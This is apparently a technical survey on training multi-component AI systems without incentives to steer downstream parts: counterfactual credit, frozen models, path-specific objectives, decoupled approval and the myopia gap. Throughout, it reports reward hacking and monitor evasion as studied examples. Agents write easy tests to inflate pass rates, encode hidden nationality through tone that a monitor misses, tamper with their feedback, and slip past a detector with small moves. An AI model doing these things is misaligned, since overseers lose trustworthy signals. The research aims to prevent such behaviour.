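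Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* tested such rewards on a problem with 100 noisy measuring devices. One agent per device decided whether to include it, and the goal was to choose a set whose errors cancelled out. Agents learned slowly when they all received G. The best reward subtracted the average of G over the agent's possible actions, instead of the value of G at one default action. With 1,000 devices, this reward beat a simple search by a factor of up to 20.

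A difference reward doesn't make a component myopic, because the default replaces the component's output only in the subtracted term. The first term still includes the downstream effects of its real output. The subtracted term doesn't depend on a_i, so an action raises D_i exactly when it raises G. Tumer and Wolpert call such a reward "factored" and note that this holds for any default. If the default tests would give the company a joint score of 3, the difference rewards for A, B and C are 2, 4 and 5, so C still scores highest.

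In a pipeline, the engineer has to be careful about the second term, because the program depends on the tests. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) resets everything that the agent's action affects, so default tests would go with a default program. Suppose the engineer instead replaced the tests but kept the program that the code-writer had written for the real ones. In the example with fixed weights, the reward would be

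[q(a) + v(y(a))] − [q(c) + v(y(a))] = q(a) − q(c).

The downstream effect cancels out, and A scores higher. A small choice in the code therefore determines whether the counterfactual preserves or removes the incentive to steer.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, brought the idea to deep learning with a method called COMA. Difference rewards usually need a simulator to compute the second term, and somebody has to choose the default. COMA trains one critic, Q, to predict the team's total future reward from everyone's actions, and credits an agent with

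A_i = Q(a_i, a_−i) − Σ π_i(a′) Q(a′, a_−i),

where the sum runs over the agent's possible actions a′, weighted by their present probabilities. The average over the agent's own policy replaces the default action, and the critic replaces the extra simulations.

Suppose the test-writer is equally likely to write easy tests, which had a combined reward of 1.4 in the earlier example, and demanding ones, which had 1.1. The baseline is the average, 1.25, so easy tests get a credit of +0.15 and demanding tests −0.15. Like V(before), this baseline cancels on average, so it only reduces the noise. In four combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft, COMA's teams won an average of 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of battles, compared with 83%, 71%, 76% and 39% for the same method with an ordinary baseline.

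### The same counterfactual in language-model teams

Researchers have recently adapted these methods to teams of language models. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, one model, the Thinker, writes out some reasoning and another, the Solver, gives the answer. The Thinker's credit starts from

R_joint − R_solo,

where R_solo is the reward when the Solver answers the question alone. If the Solver would have been right anyway, the Thinker gets nothing. The solo attempt doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, as COMA's baseline does.

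For four base models, this credit improved accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward. Results elsewhere were mixed. On a smaller set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 25% to 35% for one model and fell from 57.5% to 45% for another. The method used extra computation for the solo attempts, so the comparison isn't quite even.

A more precise approach replaces a single message. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, rely on a convenient property of teams that communicate only in text. If the log contains everything the downstream models read, engineers can return to any point in it, substitute a different message and run the rest of the team again. Their method, C3, works as follows:

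1. Save a snapshot of the current weights.
2. At one point in the log, sample several alternative messages from the model that wrote the original.
3. Continue the run from each alternative to the final reward, several times, using the snapshot for all the downstream models.
4. Credit each message with its average reward minus the average for the other alternatives.

The only error left is sampling noise, provided nothing outside the log affects the rest of the run. With four continuations per message, the ranking of alternatives correlated at 0.69 with a reference ranking based on sixteen. Two such reference rankings correlated at 0.73 with each other, so 0.69 is close to the limit. The ranking from a critic trained on the same runs correlated at only 0.29 with the reference.

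A two-model team trained with this credit scored 8.28 points higher on MATH500 than the stronger comparison method, and used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, which uses a learned critic. Chen and colleagues criticize methods that remove a whole agent, because the remaining models then receive input they wouldn't normally see. The resulting error is the same for every alternative message at a given point, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it can distort comparisons between agents.

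*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) reduces the sampling noise itself with a method called TWICE. A language model chooses each token partly at random, so a rerun with a different message may end differently by chance alone. TWICE records the random numbers by turn and line and reuses them in the rerun. Changes that make no real difference then usually lead to the same final answer. This cut the share of credits with the wrong sign from 21.7% with independent reruns to 6.9%.

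The tests of TWICE used single agents that search for information over several turns, so it assigned credit between turns rather than between separate models. Compared with ordinary group-normalized rewards, it raised average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks by 5.3 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. It generated 1.7 times as many tokens, but doubling the ordinary method's tokens raised its accuracy by only 0.7 points.

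In May 2026, C3 was the only one of the 84 works Zhang collected that explicitly estimated counterfactual credit for single messages. The method is promising for building capable teams, but it makes the test-writer's problem worse. Chen and colleagues let the downstream models respond freely to each alternative because "that divergence is the effect being priced." If easy tests raise the pass rate, the test-writer learns to write them sooner when their effect is estimated more accurately.

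### A frozen model can still be steered

C3 runs the downstream models from a snapshot, so their weights stay fixed. A designer concerned with safety might use the same computation as a source of approval, since a frozen model can't learn to cooperate with the component being trained. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task, where one step writes a summary without the applicant's nationality and the next accepts or rejects the application.

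The researchers gave each summary to a frozen decision model and used the reward from its decision as the approval for the summary. Training was otherwise the same as in MONA. The agent quickly learned to express nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions changed accordingly. Changing only the nationality in an application also changed the decisions, which confirmed that the summaries were conveying it.

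Summaries from the earlier experiment with ordinary training show how tone can do this without giving the monitor anything to flag. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application called her Welsh, the summary described a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed Welsh to English, the summary warned that she had very little disposable income.

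This is the case in the example where B wins. Freezing the decision model removed any gain from cooperating with the agent's own future decisions, but the reward still depended on how the frozen model would react. The monitor-based approval in the main experiment avoided this dependence because it didn't use the loan decision. The frozen model may have been an easier target than one in training, because once the agent found a way to steer it, that method kept working.

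The result is strong evidence against treating frozen weights as isolation. The task was built to contain an easy shortcut, so the result doesn't show how often a frozen model would cause problems elsewhere. But the result required only two steps, one hidden fact and an ordinary language model.

### Path-specific objectives

Removing the gain from steering requires a score that ignores how the downstream component responds. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed a general method for this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They divide the world into a robust part, which the agent may use to earn reward, and a "delicate" part, such as a user's political opinions, which it should not use as a means to an end. They also mention systems whose designers separate roles, as when judges must apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

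An action a is then scored by

U(a, Z_ā),

the reward that would follow if the robust part of the world responded to a while the delicate part, Z, developed as it would have under a default action ā. In the company's system, the program could be the delicate part. The score would combine the real tests with the program that the code-writer would have written from default tests. With additive values this is the fixed-output score, so it selects A. If the company declared only the code-writer's future weights delicate, it would get the fixed-weight score and B.

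The path-specific score cuts every arrow from the action to the delicate part, so no path from the action to the reward runs through that part. The argument that this removes the incentive to control that part uses a theorem about control incentives proved in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). MONA's argument uses the same theorem.

Suppose an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 point and the short path is worth 10. A person is blocking the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. The path-specific agent scores its options as if the person will stay in the way, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent starts from that new situation and takes the short path.

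The main difficulty is computing Z_ā. A real run can show what follows the real tests or what follows the default tests, but no single run shows part of the world responding to one and part to the other. Except for effects within a single time step, no amount of experiment can determine this mixture without further assumptions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore compute it in simulation and suggest three sources for the default:

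- Run a trusted policy in the simulator and record how the delicate part develops. This is the most principled choice, but it needs a good model of the whole system.
- Use a rule for how the delicate part usually changes by itself.
- Keep the delicate part as it is now, which is reasonable if it changes slowly.

They tested all three on a simulated news recommender whose users become more interested in whatever it shows them, treating the users' preferences as the delicate part. Each version added less than 15% to training time and reduced the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The simulator was already available, so the training-time figure excludes the work of building one, which would probably take the most effort in a real system.

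The users' preferences still drifted, however. Even random recommendations changed them, and accurate ones changed them more because they repeatedly showed people the same topics. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt conclude that their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it rarely do harm. This seems hard to prove in advance. A test-writer with no incentive to influence the code-writer still influences it with every test, and a code-writer prone to bad habits could develop them as a result.

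### Decoupled approval

Decoupled approval avoids simulation by drawing two actions independently from the same policy in each situation. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor scores the other. Training then makes the scored action more or less likely according to its score. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents the method for agents that can interfere with their own feedback.

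Suppose a reviewer would normally give easy tests 0.3 and demanding ones 0.7. The reviewer also sees whether the latest program passed, and if it did, adds 1 to whatever mark it gives. Suppose too that code always passes easy tests and always fails demanding ones. If the reviewer marks the tests that the code-writer used, easy tests get 1.3 and demanding tests get 0.7, so training favours easy tests.

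With decoupling, the code-writer works from one set of tests and the reviewer marks another. If the test-writer produces easy tests with probability p, the reviewer's leniency after a good downstream result raises the average mark of both kinds by p. Easy tests average 0.3 + p and demanding tests 0.7 + p, so training favours demanding tests. The downstream result still affects the marks, but its average effect is the same for both kinds of test.

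In general, if δ(k) is the honest mark for the action k under review and c is the distortion caused by the action taken, the average update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] E[∇log π(k)].

The last factor is zero for any policy, so the distortion drops out. The average of the product splits this way only if k and c are independent, so the agent draws the two actions separately.

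Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D room where the agent collects apples and can push two blocks whose distance apart encodes its feedback. With standard training, the agent interfered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and earned a true reward of only 1.0. Optimizing each step for approval alone reduced interference to 26% or 18%, depending on the learning algorithm, and adding decoupling reduced it to 12% or 6%. The better decoupled agent earned 13.7, close to the 14.8 earned by an agent trained on rewards it couldn't alter. That agent also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes.

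Penalizing interference worked much worse. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught every case of interference by a separate agent, then used it to penalize a new agent. The new agent learned to move each block a little at a time and interfered in 84% of episodes.

The proof assumes that a distortion adds the same amount to every possible mark. Suppose instead that the reviewer's good mood raises only the marks of easy tests, because easy tests have just worked. Easy tests then average 0.3 + p and demanding tests 0.7, so training favours easy tests whenever p is above 0.4. Uesato and colleagues recognize this problem and suspect that the guarantee could still hold if such self-promoting actions are rare enough. The example fits this, since training favours easy tests only once they are common.

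Decoupling also makes the reviewer's job harder, because the reviewer has to judge tests that nobody will use, without seeing what they would have led to. The experiment didn't test this difficulty, since its approval came from a network already trained on the true rewards. Decoupling stops the executed action from affecting the marks, but it doesn't change the reviewer's standards, so a reviewer who sincerely prefers easy tests because they are likely to give a high pass rate will still favor them.

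### Answers that nobody reads

Designers can also hold the downstream response fixed when a forecast influences the outcome it predicts. In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally and at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time, people read the answer.

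Let I_E be 1 when the system erases the answer and 0 otherwise, and let S be a proper score that compares the answer o with the outcome F. The reward is

R = I_E S(F, o).

The best answer is the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. Manipulating readers can't increase the oracle's reward, because the oracle gets no reward when anyone reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with two copies of the world. The answer influences the actual copy, but the reward depends only on the copy without readers.

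Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have made 6, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error therefore fell to zero for unread predictions but stayed high for the ones people read. A fixed-point forecaster of the kind described earlier would predict 10.5, and the profit would be 10.5 once that prediction was published.

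Here the designer holds the readers' response fixed by training the oracle only on answers that the system actually erased before anyone read them. Collecting enough of these can take a lot of work. If the system erases one answer in a hundred, 10,000 training examples require a million questions. Each erased answer also has to be scored against a real outcome, so if the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even though nobody has seen the oracle's advice. People also can't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first would then learn to predict a world influenced by the second one's answer.

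*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning, so real users never lose an answer. But the designer again depends on a simulation, this time of how the world would develop without the answer.

### Choosing the default

When a designer fixes the downstream response, the choice of default can change which output is best, whereas in a difference reward it affects only how quickly the component learns. Suppose the company scores tests by how many mistakes they find in a default program. If that program is perfect, no correct test finds a mistake, so every set scores zero. If it returns the first number in the list, tests with unordered lists score well. If it handles odd-length lists correctly but fails on even-length ones, only tests with even-length lists score above zero.

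The default also determines how useful a forecast is. In the earlier example, a job passes with probability 0.2 + 0.5p when the forecaster reports p, because the company gives more computing time to jobs with higher forecasts. A counterfactual forecaster needs a rule for jobs whose forecast nobody reads. If those jobs get no extra time, the forecaster learns to report 0.2, and a job's real chance of passing once people read that forecast is 0.3. If they get the time that a forecast of 0.5 would bring, the forecaster learns to report 0.45, and the real chance is 0.425. Both rules remove the incentive to manipulate, but the second gives the company much more accurate forecasts.

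A default close to normal operation is therefore usually more useful, but it mustn't depend on the output being evaluated, even indirectly, because that would restore the path to the reward. The designer would like the default program to resemble what the code-writer would really write for these tests, but the score has to ignore that program.

### Situations that never occur

Scoring a component with a fixed output may evaluate it in a situation that never arises in the real system. The tests and the default program come from different runs and may not fit together. If the tests call a function named "median" and the default program calls it "middle", every test fails, however good it is. Training could then teach the test-writer to match the default program's conventions, which would not help the actual code-writer.

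In a text pipeline, engineers can produce combinations that a physical experiment can't, so they don't need to simulate them. For example, they can run a code-writer on default tests, keep the program, and then run the real tests on it. This gives the correct score for that combination, but the combination may still not be a sensible one. If engineers use a learned critic instead of a rerun, the score depends on the critic's estimates for such mismatched pairs, which may be poor because it was trained on few of them.

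Even an accurate counterfactual score measures a system the company isn't running. In the first example, set A scores 6 with the default program, but the real system scores 5 with A and could have scored 8 with C. The 3-point difference is a real loss if C's higher score reflects better programs, but not if the code-writer has only learned to do well on its own tests.

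## How much capability the isolation costs

An isolated component can't prepare its output for the components that will use it, so the whole system may perform worse. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) defines this cost precisely as the myopia gap and measures it in small language models. Other researchers have compared joint and separate training in communicating agents, robots and language-model pipelines. The separately trained systems ranged from learning almost nothing to clearly outperforming the jointly trained ones.

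### The myopia gap

Suppose a system has n components in a row. Component i has weights θ_i and a loss ℓ_i, which depends on its own weights and on those of the components before it. The loss of the whole system is the sum

ℓ = ℓ₁(θ₁) + ℓ₂(θ₁, θ₂) + … + ℓ_n(θ₁, …, θ_n).

The system is myopic if every θ_i minimizes ℓ_i alone, taking the earlier weights as given. The myopia gap is

(lowest ℓ of any myopic system) − (lowest ℓ of any system).

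It can't be negative, because the second minimum covers every possible system, including the myopic ones.

Wu and colleagues divide the gap into two parts. The myopia bonus is the change in a component's own loss when it stops preparing for later components, and it is zero or negative. The myopia malus is the resulting change in the later components' losses, which is zero or positive. In the earlier example with one weight per component, suppose the downstream weight stays at 3. Joint training settles on an upstream weight of 2.8 and isolated training on 1, so

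bonus: 0 − 3.24 = −3.24

malus: 36 − 0.36 = 35.64

gap: 35.64 − 3.24 = 32.4.

If the downstream weight can train too, the gap disappears.

A small gap shows that isolation reduces capability only slightly, but joint training may still change the upstream component substantially. The bonus and the malus can both be large and nearly cancel. Joint training then greatly lowers the component's own accuracy to help the later components, but the system gains little overall.

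### Blocking gradients between positions in a text

Wu and colleagues measure the gap by treating each position in a text as a component. A Transformer predicts the next token at every position, partly from vectors it computed at earlier positions. In ordinary training, the loss at position 40 therefore sends a gradient back to the computation at position 10.

There are two possible reasons the vectors at position 10 are useful at position 40. One is "pre-caching", where training has shaped the earlier computation to help with the later prediction. The other is "breadcrumbs", where the features that help the model predict the next token also happen to help with later predictions.

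To separate the two, Wu and colleagues put a stop-gradient on the vectors that each position reads from earlier ones, so that each loss trains only the computation at its own position. All positions share the same weights, which requires a small change to the definition. Shared weights θ̃ are myopic if choosing θ = θ̃ minimizes

ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ̃, θ) + … + ℓ_n(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ).

Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training with blocked gradients converges to weights that make the best possible present predictions from what the earlier positions have already computed. One condition is strong convexity, which real neural networks don't satisfy, so the proof supports the method but doesn't guarantee its results.

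They first built a task that rewards preparation. At each position the model receives a random number x and a switch, which is on with probability p. The right answer is x when the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers when it is on. A good strategy is to compute and store the sine of each number as it arrives, even though the current answer doesn't need it. A model that hasn't done this must compute ten sines at once when the switch is on.

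With p = 0.3, two-layer models reached a normalized loss of 0.0030 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training. Always answering zero would have scored 1.26, so the myopic model had learned very little. Ordinary training taught the model to prepare even at p = 0.01, where any given sine has a 90% chance of never being useful. Its loss there was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic training.

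The gap was much smaller on real text. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch and measured its cross-entropy, the average loss per token. It was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that couldn't use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Reading earlier positions therefore lowered the loss by 2.05 for the ordinary model and by 1.93 for the myopic model, or 94% as much. On a long text from a collection of books, the myopic model did slightly better at the first few positions, where there is little earlier preparation to use, and then fell behind.

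Wu and colleagues also trained a second GPT-2 that read the vectors for earlier tokens from the frozen ordinary model, so it had no reason to prepare for later tokens itself. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. Preparing for later tokens therefore made the ordinary model only slightly worse at predicting the next one.

The same architecture showed a much larger gap in arithmetic. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%. In another test, the researchers padded pairs of five-digit numbers with extra zeros. Padding improved the ordinary model's accuracy, probably because it could use the extra positions for intermediate calculations, but the myopic model's accuracy fell from 39% to 5%.

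The gap on text also grew with size in Pythia, a family of language models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at least from the 70-million model upwards. This suggests that larger models prepare more. But Wu and colleagues only further trained finished checkpoints from ordinary training, so the results don't show how large the gap would be if the models were myopic from the start. SOLO's gap narrowed with size, though its cuts ran between layers and each module trained on the final target.

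### Later measurements

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained four-layer Transformers, far smaller than GPT-2, on simple children's stories, with ten random seeds for each method. The average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is more than six times the one for GPT-2, so model size alone can't predict how large the gap will be.

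The two studies used different text and training, and they also cut the gradient at different points. To read an earlier vector, a position uses two sets of weights that turn it into a key and a value. Wu and colleagues stop the gradient before these weights, so later losses can still train them. Rofin and colleagues stop it after them, so later losses can't improve how the model encodes earlier positions for reading. Stopping it there probably explains some of the larger gap, because it removes one way for later positions to adapt.

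Both groups also used the same weights at every position. Training at a position where a feature is useful can teach the shared weights to compute it, and they then compute it at positions where it isn't useful too. Myopic training therefore still produces some features that only help at later positions. Separate models wouldn't get this benefit, so isolating them could reduce capability more.

Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, looked at a possible benefit of separation. They suspected that predicting the next token and storing information for later tokens compete when the same vectors do both. Their model inserts an extra token after each input token. The extra positions make the predictions, and later positions can read only the most recent extra position, so the input positions have to carry the long-term information.

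Monea and colleagues separate the job of predicting the next token from that of preparing for later tokens, but don't block gradients from later losses. The separated model's loss was lower by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.68 billion, but it also does up to twice as much computation per input token. A control with the same extra computation but no separation closed much of the difference, leaving an advantage of about 0.02 at every size. So the competition between the two jobs seems to be real but small, and the growing benefit in larger models came from the extra computation. The design suggests that engineers can reduce the competition without giving up preparation.

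### Agents that learn to send messages

Blocking gradients between separate agents can remove almost all the benefit of communication. In 2016 experiments, Foerster and colleagues compared DIAL, in which gradients pass through messages, with RIAL, in which senders learn only from a shared reward.

One task was a riddle about prisoners who enter a room one at a time and can communicate only through a light switch. They win if one of them correctly announces that everyone has visited the room. With three agents, DIAL and RIAL both learned the best strategy within 5,000 episodes, but DIAL was faster when the agents shared weights. With four agents, RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents that couldn't communicate.

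In a harder task, each of two agents saw a handwritten digit and had to convey it in four one-bit messages. DIAL's agents learned a binary code for the digits, while RIAL's failed to learn the task.

A simplified game shows why the gradient helped so much. Agent 1 sees a random bit s₁ and sends a message. Agent 2 sees the message and its own random bit s₂, then chooses an action a₂. The reward is

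(−1)^(s₁ + s₂ + a₂).

Until agent 2 has learned what the messages mean, the average reward is zero whichever message agent 1 sends, so RIAL gives agent 1 nothing to learn from. DIAL multiplies each error by how strongly agent 2's predicted reward depends on the message. That dependence varies with s₂ and a₂, so the positive and negative errors no longer cancel.

Full isolation would reduce performance further, because the senders would also lose the shared reward. The messages in these tasks don't directly affect the reward, so an isolated sender would have no training signal, and the receiver could only learn to interpret the messages of an untrained sender. A designer could avoid much of this loss by giving the sender a local objective, such as encoding its digit accurately, but would first have to know that the digit mattered.

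### A robot that improved with isolation

Driess and colleagues, at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, call their combination of a stop-gradient and coarse action targets "knowledge insulation".

The fairest comparison is between two versions that differ only in whether they have the stop-gradient. The version without it performed significantly worse when putting household items in a drawer in surroundings new to the robot, and it had trouble following instructions. When clearing a table, that version did well if its training data came from one kind of robot, but worse if the data came from many. In these tests, isolation either improved performance or reduced it little, if at all.

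An older design, π₀, which has neither the stop-gradient nor the coarse actions, needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance on the table task. Much of this difference probably comes from the additional training signal. Predicting both kinds of action adds about 20% to the computation, but training still takes less computation overall because it needs fewer steps.

The results on standard benchmarks were less decisive. On DROID, a set of real tabletop tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and π₀ scored 0.49 ± 0.09. On a set of ten long simulated tasks, the insulated model succeeded 85.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for the best competing method. Isolation probably didn't cause that gap, since π₀ succeeded 85.2% of the time without it.

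Isolation helped here even though a myopia gap can't be negative, because the gap is between the best possible systems, while the experiment compared the systems that training actually found. Joint training could in principle find a system at least as good as the insulated one, but here the untrained action expert's gradients interfered with training.

Other robotics groups have since adopted the design. *FineART* uses it for two-armed robots. *LabVLA* (2026), a model for laboratory robots, uses it to keep the action module's gradients from weakening the backbone's understanding of instructions and rare instruments. *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey from November 2026, describes it as a refinement applicable to several families of robot models.

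### Planners and executors

Many language-model agents have a planner, which decides what to do next, and an executor, which carries it out. Comparisons of training the two jointly and separately give conflicting results, partly because they change other things besides the training signal.

In *PilotRL* (2025), a planner and an executor trained as separate models performed 5.63% worse than one model that learned both jobs end-to-end. During joint training, the planner's reward dropped for a while. The researchers suspect that it was adapting its plans to what the executor could do, which isolation would prevent. But the joint version also combined both jobs in one set of weights, so the 5.63% doesn't measure the effect of isolation alone.

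*Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (2026) reports mostly the opposite. It compares training only the planner, with the executor frozen, against training one set of weights to do both jobs. The table gives success rates on four groups of web tasks.

| Tasks | Planner only | Joint, shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 68.3% | 48.8% |
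| Maps | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| Courses | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Recipes | 28.9% | 13.3% |

The researchers blame competing objectives, because one model had to learn both long-range planning and precise actions. Jointly training two separate models might have avoided this conflict. Freezing the executor also doesn't isolate the planner if the planner's reward depends on what the executor does with its plans. The result is therefore better evidence about how much sharing weights reduces capability than about how much isolation does.

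Neither comparison shows a designer how much performance falls when two models keep separate weights and only the upstream reward changes. MONA's experiment with tests and code changes only the reward, but it uses one model for both steps.

### What makes isolation cheap or expensive

The best predictor of the cost is whether the component's own task already rewards the intermediate work that later components need. In the stories experiment, Rofin and colleagues could read parts of speech and grammatical relations from the myopic models' vectors about as well as from the ordinary ones. Knowing that a word is a verb helps predict the next word, so a myopic model learns to identify verbs without any training signal from later positions.

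Their "conditioned majority" task is the opposite case. The model reads ten random tokens and must output the token that most often followed the letter A. Its first layer has to mark each token that follows an A so that its second layer can count them. These marks don't help predict the random tokens, so no local loss rewards making them, and the myopic models never learned the task.

Computer code may be closer to this second case. In Google's language model Gemma 2, Rofin and colleagues removed one learned feature at a time and measured the ratio of its effect on later predictions to its effect on the next one. Features with unusually large or small ratios were more likely to concern code, mathematics or the structure of text. Strengthening the features with the largest ratios made the model write more code. This fits the multiplication results and suggests that average loss on ordinary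 text may understate how much isolation would impair formal reasoning.

A designer can make up for the lost capability by writing a better local objective. When Driess and colleagues froze the backbone, which left it with no objective, the robot's success rate was 0%. They also compared two ways of encoding the coarse actions that the backbone learns to predict. A simple encoding worked better than training on continuous actions alone, but worse than an encoding that compressed each movement over time. Both encodings were used with the same stop-gradient, so the difference between them came from the quality of the local target.

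Setting a good local target for an isolated component often requires extra information. *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes systems in which one model finds documents and another uses them to answer a question. Joint training rewards the first model for finding documents that improve the answer, whereas training it alone requires labels marking which documents are relevant.

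More cuts usually reduce capability more, as in the image classifiers whose error rose with every further division. But the number of cuts alone is not a reliable guide to the reduction. Wu and colleagues made 63 cuts in each 64-token text and lost only 0.12. One likely reason is that a later position still has access to the earlier tokens, even if the model prepared nothing else at those positions. In the image classifiers, later modules could not recover information that an early module had discarded. The company's system is more like the text model, because the code-writer receives the original request as well as the tests.

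Isolation also loses less capability if the downstream component can adapt to what it receives. *Bridging the Capability Gap* (2025) alternates between training a planner and training a "grounding" model that turns the planner's subgoals into actions. The planner learns to prefer subgoals that the grounding model handles well, and the grounding model then trains on the planner's subgoals. The researchers argue that neither step can lower the system's expected reward. An isolated design can't train the planner this way, but it can still train the grounding model on the planner's subgoals. This recovers some of the lost capability, provided the subgoals contain what the grounding model needs.

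### Lost performance and lost score

A drop in the measured result is a real loss only if the measure reflects what people want. The myopia gap on text reflects a real loss fairly well, because a model can't make the next word of an existing document easier to predict. Easier tests raise the company's pass rate, so it isn't a reliable measure of the loss.

Suppose the company trains its system both ways, then runs the finished programs on a separate set of trusted tests that played no part in training. With invented figures:

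| Training | Passes on its own tests | Passes on trusted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 90% | 50% |
| Isolated | 60% | 58% |

By its own tests, the company has lost 30 points. By the trusted tests, it has gained 8. Joint training had inflated the pass rate by 40 points and isolated training by only 2, and this difference of 38 points accounts for the disagreement:

measured loss (30) = real loss (−8) + difference in inflation (38).

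A company that looked only at its own pass rate would abandon isolation, concluding that it greatly reduced capability. In MONA's results, too, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

Isolation can also remove an exploit and a useful ability together. In Heath's experiment with learned approval, the best agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, so most of the lost performance was real ability. To tell the two kinds of loss apart, the company needs a measure that wasn't used to train any of the components and is hard enough to reveal faulty programs. If the trusted tests were also easy, both systems would score well and the comparison wouldn't show the difference between them.

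## How an isolated component can still come to serve downstream outcomes

A company that gives its test-writer a local objective no longer trains it directly on the pass rate, but will probably still look at that rate when deciding which version to ship, which past jobs to train it on and when to retrain it. Each of these decisions can become a leak, a route by which downstream results still influence an isolated component's training. Even without a leak, the component may favour downstream results because of habits it had before the isolated training began.

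### Keeping the version that scores best

Suppose the company uses the earlier local objective of one point for correct tests, so only random drift changes the probability p of easy tests. The company trains ten copies of the test-writer with different random seeds and connects each to the code-writer. It keeps the copy with the highest pass rate and starts the next round from it.

As before, a weight θ sets p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and the pass rate is 0.3 + 0.6p. Suppose each round of drift changes θ by a normally distributed random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The company keeps the copy with the highest θ because it has the highest pass rate. The largest of ten such changes is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so θ rises by about 0.77 per round.

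| Rounds of selection | θ | Easy tests | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 68% | 71% |
| 2 | 1.54 | 82% | 79% |
| 3 | 2.31 | 91% | 85% |
| 5 | 3.85 | 98% | 89% |

After five rounds nearly all the tests are easy, even though no copy receives an update based on the pass rate. None of the designs described so far prevents this leak. Stop-gradients, local objectives, approval and fixed-output scores control the updates to a copy, and freezing ends them, but none of them determines which copy the company keeps. Choosing a learning rate or a checkpoint (a saved stage of training) by pass rate has the same effect.

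A local objective that discourages the habit can hold it back. Suppose the score also rewards catching faulty programs. If training on it lowers θ by 1 per round, selection adds back only 0.77, so easy tests become rarer. If training lowers θ by only 0.5, easy tests become more common.

Selection of this kind also conveys little information. Choosing one copy out of ten conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so five rounds convey at most about 17 bits. That is plenty to strengthen a simple behavior that already varies between copies, but very little for building an elaborate strategy.

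The remedy is to choose between versions by their local scores or by a rule fixed in advance, such as always taking the last checkpoint. The company could also choose using trusted tests that played no part in training. Downstream results would still influence the test-writer, so it wouldn't be isolated, but the selection would at least favour better programs.

### What an outer loop did to short-sighted learners

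Krueger and colleagues tested this kind of selection by building two problems in which a learner can make its future task easier by performing slightly worse now. Both problems are simple enough that a learner with any reason to do this should succeed.

In the first problem, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero next time. With squared error, this raises the current loss by about 0.25 and lowers the next step's expected loss by σ², the first number's usual variance. A learner that looks ahead should therefore do this whenever σ² is more than 0.25, while a myopic one never should.

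The other problem is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives its reward.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should defect, and cooperating counts as failing to be myopic.

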